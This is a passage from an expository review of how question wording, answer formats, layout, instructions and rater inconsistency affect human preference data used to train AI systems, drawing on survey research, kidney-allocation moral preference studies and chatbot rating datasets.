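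Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) object more broadly in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that a speaker's choice of wording can convey an opinion. People who describe a chatbot as wrong 5% of the time probably think that 5% is worth worrying about, and a listener can reasonably infer this. But if a developer picked the wording without much thought, it doesn't reflect the developer's opinion, and the resulting shift in answers reveals nothing about respondents' values, even if they reacted sensibly.

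### Forbidding and not allowing

Survey respondents may not treat words that look like opposites, such as "allow" and "forbid", as opposites. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported asking some Americans whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Only 25% of those with an opinion would allow the speeches, but 46% would not forbid them. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) cites this 21-point gap. Most people still opposed the speeches under both wordings.

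The gap is unusually reliable. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that it appeared in 36 repetitions of the experiment across ten countries and seven languages. But its size varies greatly with the subject, so a developer can't correct the answers by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

The experiments in Bregje Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* suggest that people have much the same attitude whichever question they get, but translate it into "yes" or "no" differently. Someone who mildly dislikes the speeches may find a ban too harsh and permission too welcoming, and so say no to both. About 21% of Rugg's respondents held a position of this kind, assuming nobody would both allow and forbid the speeches.

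Holleman considers the "forbid" and "allow" questions equally valid. The error is treating "not forbidden" as "allowed". A developer asking about insulting jokes could avoid this error by offering answers in between, such as a chatbot that tells such jokes only when a user asks.

Rating scales have a similar problem. In 12 Dutch experiments, Kamoen and colleagues asked readers whether a text was, for example, personal, impersonal, or somewhere on a scale between the two. On a scale of about seven points, readers judged a text 0.59 points more personal when asked how impersonal it was. Such effects held up across experiments for five of the 13 word pairs. With many other questions, researchers have found that people tend to do the opposite and agree with whichever statement they read. A questionnaire that asks only whether a chatbot is "helpful", "clear" and "fair" can't distinguish real approval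 from a habit of agreeing.

Mentioning a value in a question can change the answers even when the facts stay the same. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans said that someone who opposed all churches and religion should be allowed to speak in their community. When the question was about allowing "the freedom to speak", 71.7% agreed. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries and found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six.

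They concluded that the word matters where freedom is an especially prominent value. If so, the change in answers is evidence of what people care about. It also makes international comparisons harder, because the same question can sway people in one country but not in another. A developer should therefore test wordings separately in each country.

### Choosing, pricing and rating

People's preferences can depend on the task they are given, such as choosing between options or pricing them, even when the wording stays the same. In the preference reversals that Slovic studied, people choose a safer bet over a riskier one with a larger prize, but put a higher price on the riskier one. To find the cause, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash (*The Causes of Preference Reversal*, 1990).

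Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $8 and the riskier one at $15. The researchers then offer $10 in cash instead of either bet. If the person takes the $10 over the riskier bet, $15 was too high a price. If the person prefers the riskier bet to $10, and $10 to the safer bet, their choices are circular, because they had chosen the safer bet over the riskier one. Overpricing the riskier bet by itself explained about two-thirds of the reversals, and circular choices explained only a tenth. This fits the explanation that people start from the size of the prize when they set a price.

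People's preferences can also depend on whether they see options together or separately. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for a music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but it is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary for comparison.

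The same could happen with chatbot answers. A rater who sees only one answer will notice if it is clumsy but may not notice if it leaves out a side effect. The omission becomes obvious when the rater also sees an answer that mentions the side effect.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with pairwise choices, using 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Some Mechanical Turk workers rated each answer from 1 to 7, while others picked the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format, then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison.

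| Result for a pair of answers | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

The formats therefore disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. The paper's introduction gives 58%, but it seems to have swapped the human result with that of GPT-3.5, the language model the researchers also tested. Either way, most disagreements involved a tie, and only about one pair in seven was a true reversal.

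Different people also gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the disagreement would have occurred even if everyone had used the same format. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the combined choice of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called it a tie. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. Two combined judgments should agree more often than one person's judgment and a combined one, so the format probably had some effect. But the headline figure suggests a much larger effect than the evidence supports.

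The format also affected which reward model seemed better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained one. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore mistake an effect of the format for an improvement in the model.

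In a later test, the same experts both rated and compared the same paintings, so any difference between the formats can't come from using different people. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that the experts agreed more closely when comparing. Their individual rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared paintings and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them.

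One reason is that people use scales differently. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of ratings at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. A 3 is therefore above average for one expert and below average for another. A developer can subtract each person's average rating before combining the scores, provided everyone has rated a similar mix of material.

Answer formats sometimes give different results because they measure different things. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged a person's and an AI system's notes on language that demeans disabled people. They rated the two sets of notes about equally well when judging sentence by sentence. But when asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI, 23.4% chose the person and 32.7% had no preference. The researchers suggest that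 the AI's notes may have seemed more coherent or easier to read as a whole, which ratings of single sentences wouldn't capture.

Although comparisons often produce more agreement, they leave out how much each question matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) includes a short proof of this. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer about chest pain and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. Two people agree on both points, but one wants a model mainly for health and the other mainly for poems. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that learns only from them must recommend the same model to both people, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. The developer would have to ask how serious each difference is, or have people compare the models as a whole.

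### Ties, "don't know" and the number of options

A forced choice gives the developer an answer from everyone, even people with no preference. In the study of ableist language, if the 32.7% with no preference had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the AI would have won with 60.3%. But its share could have been anything from 43.9% to 76.6%, depending on a detail such as which set of notes came first.

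People often report ties when the answer format lets them. In a test for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters called 39 of 96 pairs of answers equally good. *Compare without Despair* (2024) found that people chose between summaries more consistently when the summaries were easier to tell apart, as we would expect if people were nearly guessing on some of the similar pairs.

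The developer then has to decide what to do with the ties, because dropping them makes a mild preference look like a strong one. Suppose 45 people prefer answer A, 15 prefer B and 40 call them equal. If the developer drops the ties, as Bansal and colleagues did when training on comparisons, A wins 75% of the remaining votes, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a lead of 1.10 points. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A has 65% and the lead is 0.62 points.

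"Equally good" is a judgment about the answers, so it also differs from "I don't know", which may come from someone who can't judge them. Smith's figures on liberals and conservatives showed that many more people say they don't know when interviewers offer that option. But some of them may be saving effort. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) found in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* that offering the option didn't make the remaining answers more reliable, and that people were more likely to choose it late in a questionnaire. A developer can offer the option and then ask those who choose it whether they lean either way, which records weak preferences separately from strong ones.

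Graded comparisons, with options such as "much better" or "slightly better", fall between a forced choice and a full rating. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The difference is plausible, but with so few answers it could be due to chance. If it is real, a developer could give the stronger preferences more weight.

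A rating scale needs enough points to register differences but few enough for people to use consistently. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman tested scales with two to 11 points and a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four points performed worst. Those with more than ten tended to be less reliable on repeated use.

The number of answer options can also determine whether a wording effect shows up. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 97 results on how people judge moral dilemmas in a foreign language. For dilemmas in which nobody has to harm another person directly, using a foreign language shifted judgments by 0.27 standard deviations when people answered on a scale with several points, but by only 0.05 when they had two options. The foreign language may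 have moved people's judgments a little without changing which side they took. The studies also differed in other ways, so the number of options may not be the only cause.

### Layout, order and instructions

A developer can change people's answers by changing only the layout of the question and its options. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans mark whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone saw the same tweets and definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts.

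| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

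Changing the layout raised the number of tweets people marked as hate speech by up to a quarter. People marked the fewest tweets on the single screen, which is probably the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two layouts, people marked fewer tweets for whichever problem came second. Kern and colleagues think people may have been less careful in the second round because they were tired.

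They then trained a small language model on the answers from each layout. The models' accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% for detecting hate speech and from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. Models trained on different layouts agreed with each other more than the people's labels did, perhaps because training averages out some of the individual differences. The layout matters more to a developer who wants to know how much hate speech there is than to one who only needs a rough filter.

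Earlier items can also affect the ratings of later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after reading several very subjective texts in a row. Showing the texts in a different random order to each person stops any one text from always benefiting from its position. It doesn't remove the effect from individual ratings, so the order still adds to disagreement between people.

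What people do just before rating may also affect their ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who first completed a step meant to draw out their lived experience with 44 who did not. The first group gave higher average harm ratings (3.12 compared with 2.78). The difference was at least as large among people without relevant lived experience (0.40) as among those with it (0.28), so the step may have made everyone more alert to harm rather than bringing out knowledge that only some people had.

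Instructions have the largest effect on how much people agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive instructions, which invite personal opinions, from prescriptive ones, which ask people to apply a written standard. They gave 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group applied detailed guidelines, and a third group had only a short definition of hate speech.

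Two people in the descriptive group gave the same answer 73.9% of the time on average, but since most tweets got the same label, they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.20. With detailed guidelines, agreement rose to 93.7% and kappa to 0.78. With the short definition, kappa was 0.15, so people seem to have still relied on their own opinions.

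Higher agreement shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, including any mistakes in them, not that the guidelines are right. Disagreement may show that people have different values if they were asked for personal opinions, but if they were asked to apply a standard, it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. A short definition is the worst compromise, because the developer may think it has collected judgments by a common standard when it has mostly collected opinions.

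People may also answer differently if they know that an AI system will learn from their answers. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Lauren Treiman and colleagues had people accept or reject offers to split a sum of money. Participants rejected unfair offers more often, at a cost to themselves, when they believed their decisions would train an AI, perhaps to teach it fairness. A developer who wants to know what people would choose for themselves should therefore be careful how it describes the task's purpose.

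### Training people to answer as the model assumes

Developers usually choose a formula for how people make comparisons and hope it fits. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the formula better. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

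For example, two clips might each start with a vehicle ten moves from the goal and last three moves. In clip A, the vehicle drives away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B, it drives straight towards the goal, for a total of −3. The most common assumption is that people compare the points earned within each clip, called the partial return. Clip A leads by two points, so the usual formula predicts that 88% of people will prefer it.

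Another assumption is that people compare the clips by regret, which is how far each one falls short of the best possible play. After clip B, the vehicle is seven moves from the goal and can finish with 40 points. After clip A, it is 13 moves away and can finish with 36. If 40 is the best possible result, clip A has a regret of four points and clip B has none, so the formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer B. An algorithm that assumes the wrong comparison could learn to value wandering around to collect coins.

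Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to follow a particular rule when comparing options. They showed some participants the relevant totals, trained others to apply the rule, and for the rest changed only the question. The first two methods worked well. Changing the question also helped, but its effects were significant only for some rules in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new game, training in one of the rules had no detectable effect, possibly because the task was tiring.

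A developer can't show people such totals for a real task, because the totals come from the scores the developer is trying to learn. It can still train people and ask them better questions. The two assumptions make no difference for most chatbot answers, since a person judges a single reply, but they could matter for AI agents that take many steps.

The game had known points, so the researchers could check whether people's answers matched a rule, but no such check exists for contested values. If a developer trains raters to ignore a chatbot's tone, their answers may fit the developer's formula better even though tone matters to users. Training is therefore safer when it explains what the question means, such as whether to judge a result or the decisions behind it, than when it tells people what to care about.

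### Splitting the sample across wordings

Asking more people reduces sampling error but not any of these effects. When support is near 50%, the margin of error for a random sample of n people is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/n), which is about three percentage points for 1,000 people and one for 10,000. If one wording produces 55% support and an equivalent one produces 45%, a developer who asks 10,000 people using only the first wording would report 54% to 56% support and be confident of a majority, even though the second wording would have shown minority support.

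The developer can measure the gap by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings. If 1,000 people are split evenly between two versions, each result has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, and the difference between them has a margin of about 6.2. A sample that size is usually enough to detect a ten-point difference but would often miss a five-point one. With 5,000 people per version, the margin for the difference falls to two points. Splitting the sample has little downside, because the developer can still average the two results if they are similar.

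Before anyone answers, the developer decides whether it wants personal opinions or judgments by a standard, then writes at least two versions of the question with the same facts. People who didn't write them should check that they are equivalent. Other versions can stress different considerations. The developer also randomises the order of items and which answer appears on the left, and tries a second answer format on part of the sample. To measure how many individuals change their answers, it has to give some people more than one version.

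Afterwards, it should publish the full wording and result for each version, along with the average. The meaning of a gap between results depends on how the versions differed.

| Difference between versions | Likely meaning of a gap | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, different phrasing | An artefact of wording | Report the range, and claim a majority only if every version produces one |
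| "Forbid" or "not allow" | Some people hold a position in between | Offer that position as an option |
| Different considerations mentioned | Those considerations matter to people | Report the versions separately, then ask again with both sides included |
| Rating or comparing | People notice different qualities in each format | Test the model in both formats |

Suppose 4,000 people answer the question about medicine doses, with 1,000 seeing each of its four versions. Support is 57% when the question describes the chatbot as "right 95% of the time" and 49% when it says "wrong 5% of the time". The eight-point gap is larger than the 4.4-point margin of error, so the developer should report support as 49% to 57% and not claim that a majority approves. Support is 68% when the question mentions patients who can't reach a doctor, and 41% when it mentions that no doctor has checked the advice.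 The developer could use this second gap to write a question about a narrower rule, under which the chatbot gives doses from an official leaflet and tells users how to reach a pharmacist.

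## Testing whether a person gives the same answer twice

To find out how many people would change their own answers, the developer has to question the same people more than once. Giving each wording to a different part of the sample can't show this.

### Four tests and a mistake that passes them all

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four ways to check whether a respondent is consistent.

| Test | What the developer changes | What a different answer may mean |
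|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item | Only the occasion | The person has no opinion, finds the choice close, has changed their mind or made a slip |
| Reword it | The words but not the meaning | The person builds the answer partly from the wording |
| Reorder it | Which option comes first | The person picks by position, often to save effort |
| Ask related items | The question, but not the value behind it | The person has no general position on that value |

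Converse used the first test when he compared interviews held two years apart. The usual score is the share of repeated items that get the same answer. Someone who picks at random between two answers will still give the same one about half the time. Few people would give exactly the same number twice on a 100-point scale, so Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings as the same if they are within 15 points.

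A test of rewording needs a comparison that asks people the same question twice in the same words. Suppose 30% of people change their answer when the wording changes. If 24% also change it when the wording stays the same, the new wording explains only about six of those 30 percentage points.

Swapping the two replies when repeating a question identifies people whom an exact repeat would miss. A respondent who always clicks on the left-hand reply appears perfectly consistent if the replies stay in place, but contradicts their earlier choice every time the replies are swapped.

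Answers to related questions are harder to interpret than answers to a repeated question. Someone might want a chatbot to be frank about a business plan but gentle about a lump that could be cancer. They may have no settled view about frankness, or they may consistently want more gentleness about health.

A respondent can pass all four tests and still misread the question. Suppose a developer asks which reply is more "helpful", meaning the one that does most to solve the user's problem, but a respondent takes it to mean the one with the most information. This person will pick the longer, denser reply on both Monday and Friday, whether it appears on the left or the right. They will do the same if the question says "useful" instead, and for every similar request. Their answers are stable and sincere, but they measure how much information a reply seems to contain rather than how well it solves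 the user's problem.

The developer can check whether people interpret a question differently by asking a few of them to explain how they understood it. It can also look for a question that two groups answer differently even though they answer the others alike, which suggests that the groups interpret that question differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answer. At 5%, a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would cost $250 more. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, which is enough to spot someone who guesses but not to rank ordinary raters. A person who would repeat 76% of their picks in the long run could easily score anywhere from 57% to 95% on a test with 20 items.

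### The same kidney patients, day after day

The most thorough repeat tests in AI research concern who should get a donated kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, which recruited 30 and 82 people. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants read about 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, but with the patients and their characteristics in a different order, so the test changed the order as well as repeating the question. The analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

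In one of the hard cases, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years, supported an elderly relative and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, had waited 3 years, had no elderly dependants, was obese and would be able to work longer hours. Participants gave A the kidney 52.9% of the time.

The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. It averaged 86.4% for this case, so the near-even split came mostly from disagreement between people, and less from individuals changing their answers. The larger study's other two hard cases averaged 85.8% and 87.9%, while its three easy cases all averaged at least 99%.

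Participants varied widely around these averages. In each case, 15 to 23 participants never changed their answer, and three or four changed it nearly half the time.

Carelessness explains little of this inconsistency. In the larger study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so they rarely noticed a slip. In the case above, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. The amount they had to compare doesn't fully explain the inconsistency either. In one easy case, the patients differed in all five characteristics, as they did in the hard cases, and stability was still 99%.

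How close the two patients were in a person's view explains more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each characteristic and used the weights to score the patients. In the hard cases, people changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were closer (a correlation of 0.54 between the gap and stability). Some of this relationship is built in, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the repeated choices.

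They also point out that a survey designed to pick the most informative questions, as the heart transplant survey was, will tend to include the ones that people answer least reliably. These are the close calls, which reveal the most about a person's weights because an easy choice fits almost any set of weights.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight characteristics per patient and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Those who stayed may well be more conscientious than those who dropped out, so the results could understate how much ordinary raters' answers vary.

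On average, these 404 people changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They did so least often when seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more often when the characteristics were evenly balanced. The researchers again found that people changed their answers more often when their scores for the two patients were close, this time using weights estimated only from cases that didn't repeat. People who took more characteristics into account also changed their answers more often.

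Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability, because six repeated cases can't show whether someone's whole way of deciding has changed. They fitted a simple statistical model to each session's 60 answers, used the models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 new choices, and counted how often the predictions matched. They then corrected for matches expected by chance. If two models agree on 80% of the choices and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.6.

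Low model stability doesn't necessarily mean that a person has changed, because models fitted to 60 answers differ for other reasons too. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with artificial respondents who applied one fixed rule without error. The models from their different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of choices in the larger study, compared with 79.6% for real people. The researchers took the gap as evidence that people change how they decide, but wavering on close calls would also lower agreement, even if a person's weights stayed constant.

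Comparing short and long gaps between sessions gives better evidence of real change. If people only wavered at random, sessions a week apart would match as well as sessions a day apart. Keswani and colleagues found that sessions further apart matched slightly less well (the correlation between the gap and model stability was −0.12). Some people's priorities apparently drift within two weeks, though not by much on average.

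The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure. This put 147 people in the steadier half on both measures and 153 in the less steady half on both. These counts don't show how common instability is, because a median split puts half the people on each side however steady they are.

Neural networks trained on 80% of a person's answers predicted the rest with an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unsteady group than for the doubly steady one. The gap was five points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's pooled answers, but it predicted every group worse than the networks trained on individuals did.

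Keswani and colleagues also tested whether predictions became less accurate over time by training a model on one session and testing it on later ones. For the doubly unsteady group, errors clearly increased with the number of questions since training for three of the four sessions used for training.

### What a stability of 86% means

Some of that lost accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose a person picks patient A 86% of the time and each answer is independent of the last. Two of their answers agree if both are A or both are B:

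0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

A person who picks A 86% of the time gives the same answer twice 76% of the time. The best possible model of this person would predict A every time and be right for 86% of single answers. A developer who sees 84% accuracy might look for a better model even though almost no improvement is possible.

Asking again helps. The majority of three answers is A if all three are A or exactly two are:

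0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.95

The majority of three answers therefore matches the person's usual choice 95% of the time, and the majority of five matches it 98% of the time. But paying for three answers to every question means the developer can afford only a third as many questions. Repeating a question makes the most sense for cases that people find hard.

Average stability would also be 86% if 72 people in 100 always gave the same answer and the other 28 guessed. Repeating the question would achieve nothing in this group, because the 72 would not change their answer and the 28 have no usual answer to recover. The kidney participants seem to have been somewhere in between, since many never changed their answer and a few came close to guessing.

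Stability scores are also inflated when people answer each case only a few times. Someone guessing between two answers who sees a case twice will match their first answer half the time, scoring 100%, and differ the other half, scoring 50%, for an average of 75%. Guessers average about 66% with six showings and about 59% with 20. A score of 70% from three sessions with two showings each is therefore barely better than guessing.

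Inconsistent answers can skew survey results even in a large group. Suppose 70% of people usually prefer A, 30% usually prefer B, and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time. A single survey will show about 64% for A, because more people switch from A to B than from B to A. A developer would correctly identify the majority but underestimate its size.

The calculation assumes that nothing biases the answers. Suppose a person would pick B 60% of the time if the question were neutral, but the developer's wording makes them pick A 86% of the time. The majority of three answers will then be A 95% of the time, so repeating the question makes the developer more confident in an answer that its own wording produced.

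### Unsteady ratings of chatbot answers

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in two datasets about chatbots, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated the same answer from the same model twice and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these cases by hand into four categories.

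| Category | What lies behind the rating | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed while answering | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty question | 4 | Fix the question or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | 1 | Train on it |

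Their clearest example of a non-attitude is a person who said "Hello" to a chatbot on three occasions, got the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. As an example of a constructed preference, they cite someone who asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and rated the chatbot's noncommittal reply 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the one time and evasive the other. The artefacts include a rating of 91 for a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words.

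The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of a set of ratings that the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, so the figure isn't an estimate of how common non-attitudes are overall, as they acknowledge. They also decided what counted as a non-attitude largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. It follows almost directly from this method that all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes.

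Another, more ordinary explanation for the "Hello" ratings is that the person may have been comparing each answer with the others shown beside it. PRISM participants usually saw several models' answers to their opening message, so the same greeting may have appeared beside a warmer one on one day and a broken one on another.

The study's overall rates call for even more caution. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) had ratings at least 15 points apart, but the median rate per person was 56.4%. The researchers conclude from this median that a typical participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated.

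The two figures seem to come from different sets of pairs; a few erratic people can't explain why one is nearly three times the other. A check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs, with an inconsistency rate of 54.9%. The researchers matched pairs by the user's message, and four answers to one message make six pairs. If every opening message had four answers, PRISM's 8,011 conversations would produce about 48,000 such pairs. Many of the 43,933 pairs are therefore probably different models' answers to the same message. Participants were supposed to rate good answers above bad ones, so different ratings within such a pair don't by themselves show inconsistency.

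Even in the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers, so 19.9% is also too high an estimate of how often people contradict themselves about the same text.

PluriHarms includes three pairs of requests that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to increase its power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

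Most people were much steadier, and 70.8% of the paired ratings on these three pairs were within 15 points of each other. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so the test can't separate the effect of the wording from random variation in a person's answers. For the reactor requests, though, the average rating was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other. Random variation wouldn't move the average that far in one direction, so either the wording influenced many people or they saw a real difference between overriding controls and maximising power.

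The study claims that for 18.6% of requests, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful. To measure inconsistency here, the researchers used a different method. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. The researchers counted a person with a high ratio as inconsistent, even though the ratings were of different requests.

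This measure can make harsh raters look consistent. Suppose one person rates five requests about self-harm 100, 100, 95, 100 and 90, and another rates them 80, 40, 60, 20 and 50. The variances are 20 and 500. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.02 and 0.5. The second person looks 25 times as inconsistent but may only have drawn finer distinctions. The first person's ratings are so close to the top of the scale that they have little room to vary.

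Ghafouri and colleagues found that people with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. The half with lower ratios rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers interpret this as evidence that unstable raters are more permissive. A ceiling effect could produce at least part of this pattern, and a developer who removed the "inconsistent" half might mainly remove lenient people.

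Some verdicts would also flip no matter which raters the developer removed. In simulations with five raters per request, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers drew only from the half of raters with lower ratios, and 11 changed when they drew only from the half with higher ratios. They would need to compare these results with those from a random half to show how many flips are due to consistency. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

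Those problems weaken the estimates more than they weaken the basic argument. Some people did give very different ratings to the same answer, and standard preference data would have recorded only one of those ratings. A better test would show people the same answers alongside the same alternatives on different days, then reword only some of the answers.

### Whether a richer model of noise is enough

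Engineers might argue that statistical models can already handle unstable answers. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a probability to each choice, which allows for people changing their answers. Developers can also add a reliability score for each rater and a difficulty score for each item.

The kidney studies give this reply considerable support. People wavered most when they valued the two patients about equally, as the formula predicts. For close calls, a model that treats inconsistency as chance describes people fairly well, and a developer would lose information by discarding their answers.

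If everyone answers each question once, the model can estimate a rater's reliability only from how well they agree with other people. A devout person who consistently objects to religious jokes may then look as unreliable as someone who clicks at random. Repeating a small set of items separates them, because the devout person will object again.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that their categories need different treatment, not just more parameters. They add that ordinary noise models can't easily handle inconsistency that leans in one direction, but their evidence for it depends on the ratio that the ceiling effect distorts. The stronger point is that no reliability score can reveal a question that everyone misread in the same way.

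### Telling a change of mind from fatigue

A person who gives different answers on different days may have learned something, become tired or stopped paying attention. Attention checks catch the worst inattention. Keswani and colleagues used two per session and excluded everyone who failed one, yet the remaining people still changed up to a fifth of their answers on the harder cases. Answer times also help, since a changed answer given after two seconds suggests inattention more than one given after 20.

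A developer can learn more by showing an item at the start and end of each of two sessions, a few days apart. The order of the four answers then gives a clue to why the answers differ.

| First session, start and end | Second session, start and end | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | Something that builds up during a session, such as fatigue |
| A, A | B, B | A change of mind between sessions |
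| A, B | B, B | A change of mind during the first session |
| A, B | B, A | A close call or a guess |

A single item proves little because a person who guesses will produce each of these patterns one time in eight, counting the versions with A and B exchanged. The developer has to look for a pattern that appears more often than that across many items or people.

Fatigue matters more if it shifts raters' answers in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately. Suppose a fifth of all judgments come from raters in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply. The overall share of picks for that reply rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or three percentage points. Collecting more judgments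 from the same workforce won't reduce this shift.

If the share rises from 50% to 53%, the reward model scores the comforting reply 0.12 points higher. Training can magnify even a small difference. By Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula for an ideally trained model, training with a penalty of 0.1 for drifting from the starting model would multiply the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

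Nobody has measured whether strain makes raters' preferences drift. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and the authors offer their numbers only as illustrations. A company with timestamps and rater codes could check whether preferences drift during a session, especially after a run of disturbing prompts. It would have to account for changes in the topics, models and instructions over the same period, which could also cause drift.

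The kidney participants show how hard it can be to tell fatigue from learning. Those with steadier answers relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have grown tired of weighing eight characteristics and fallen back on the most important one, or may have discovered through practice which characteristics they really cared about. Sessions were often days apart, so tiredness should have worn off in between, but boredom with the task might not have.

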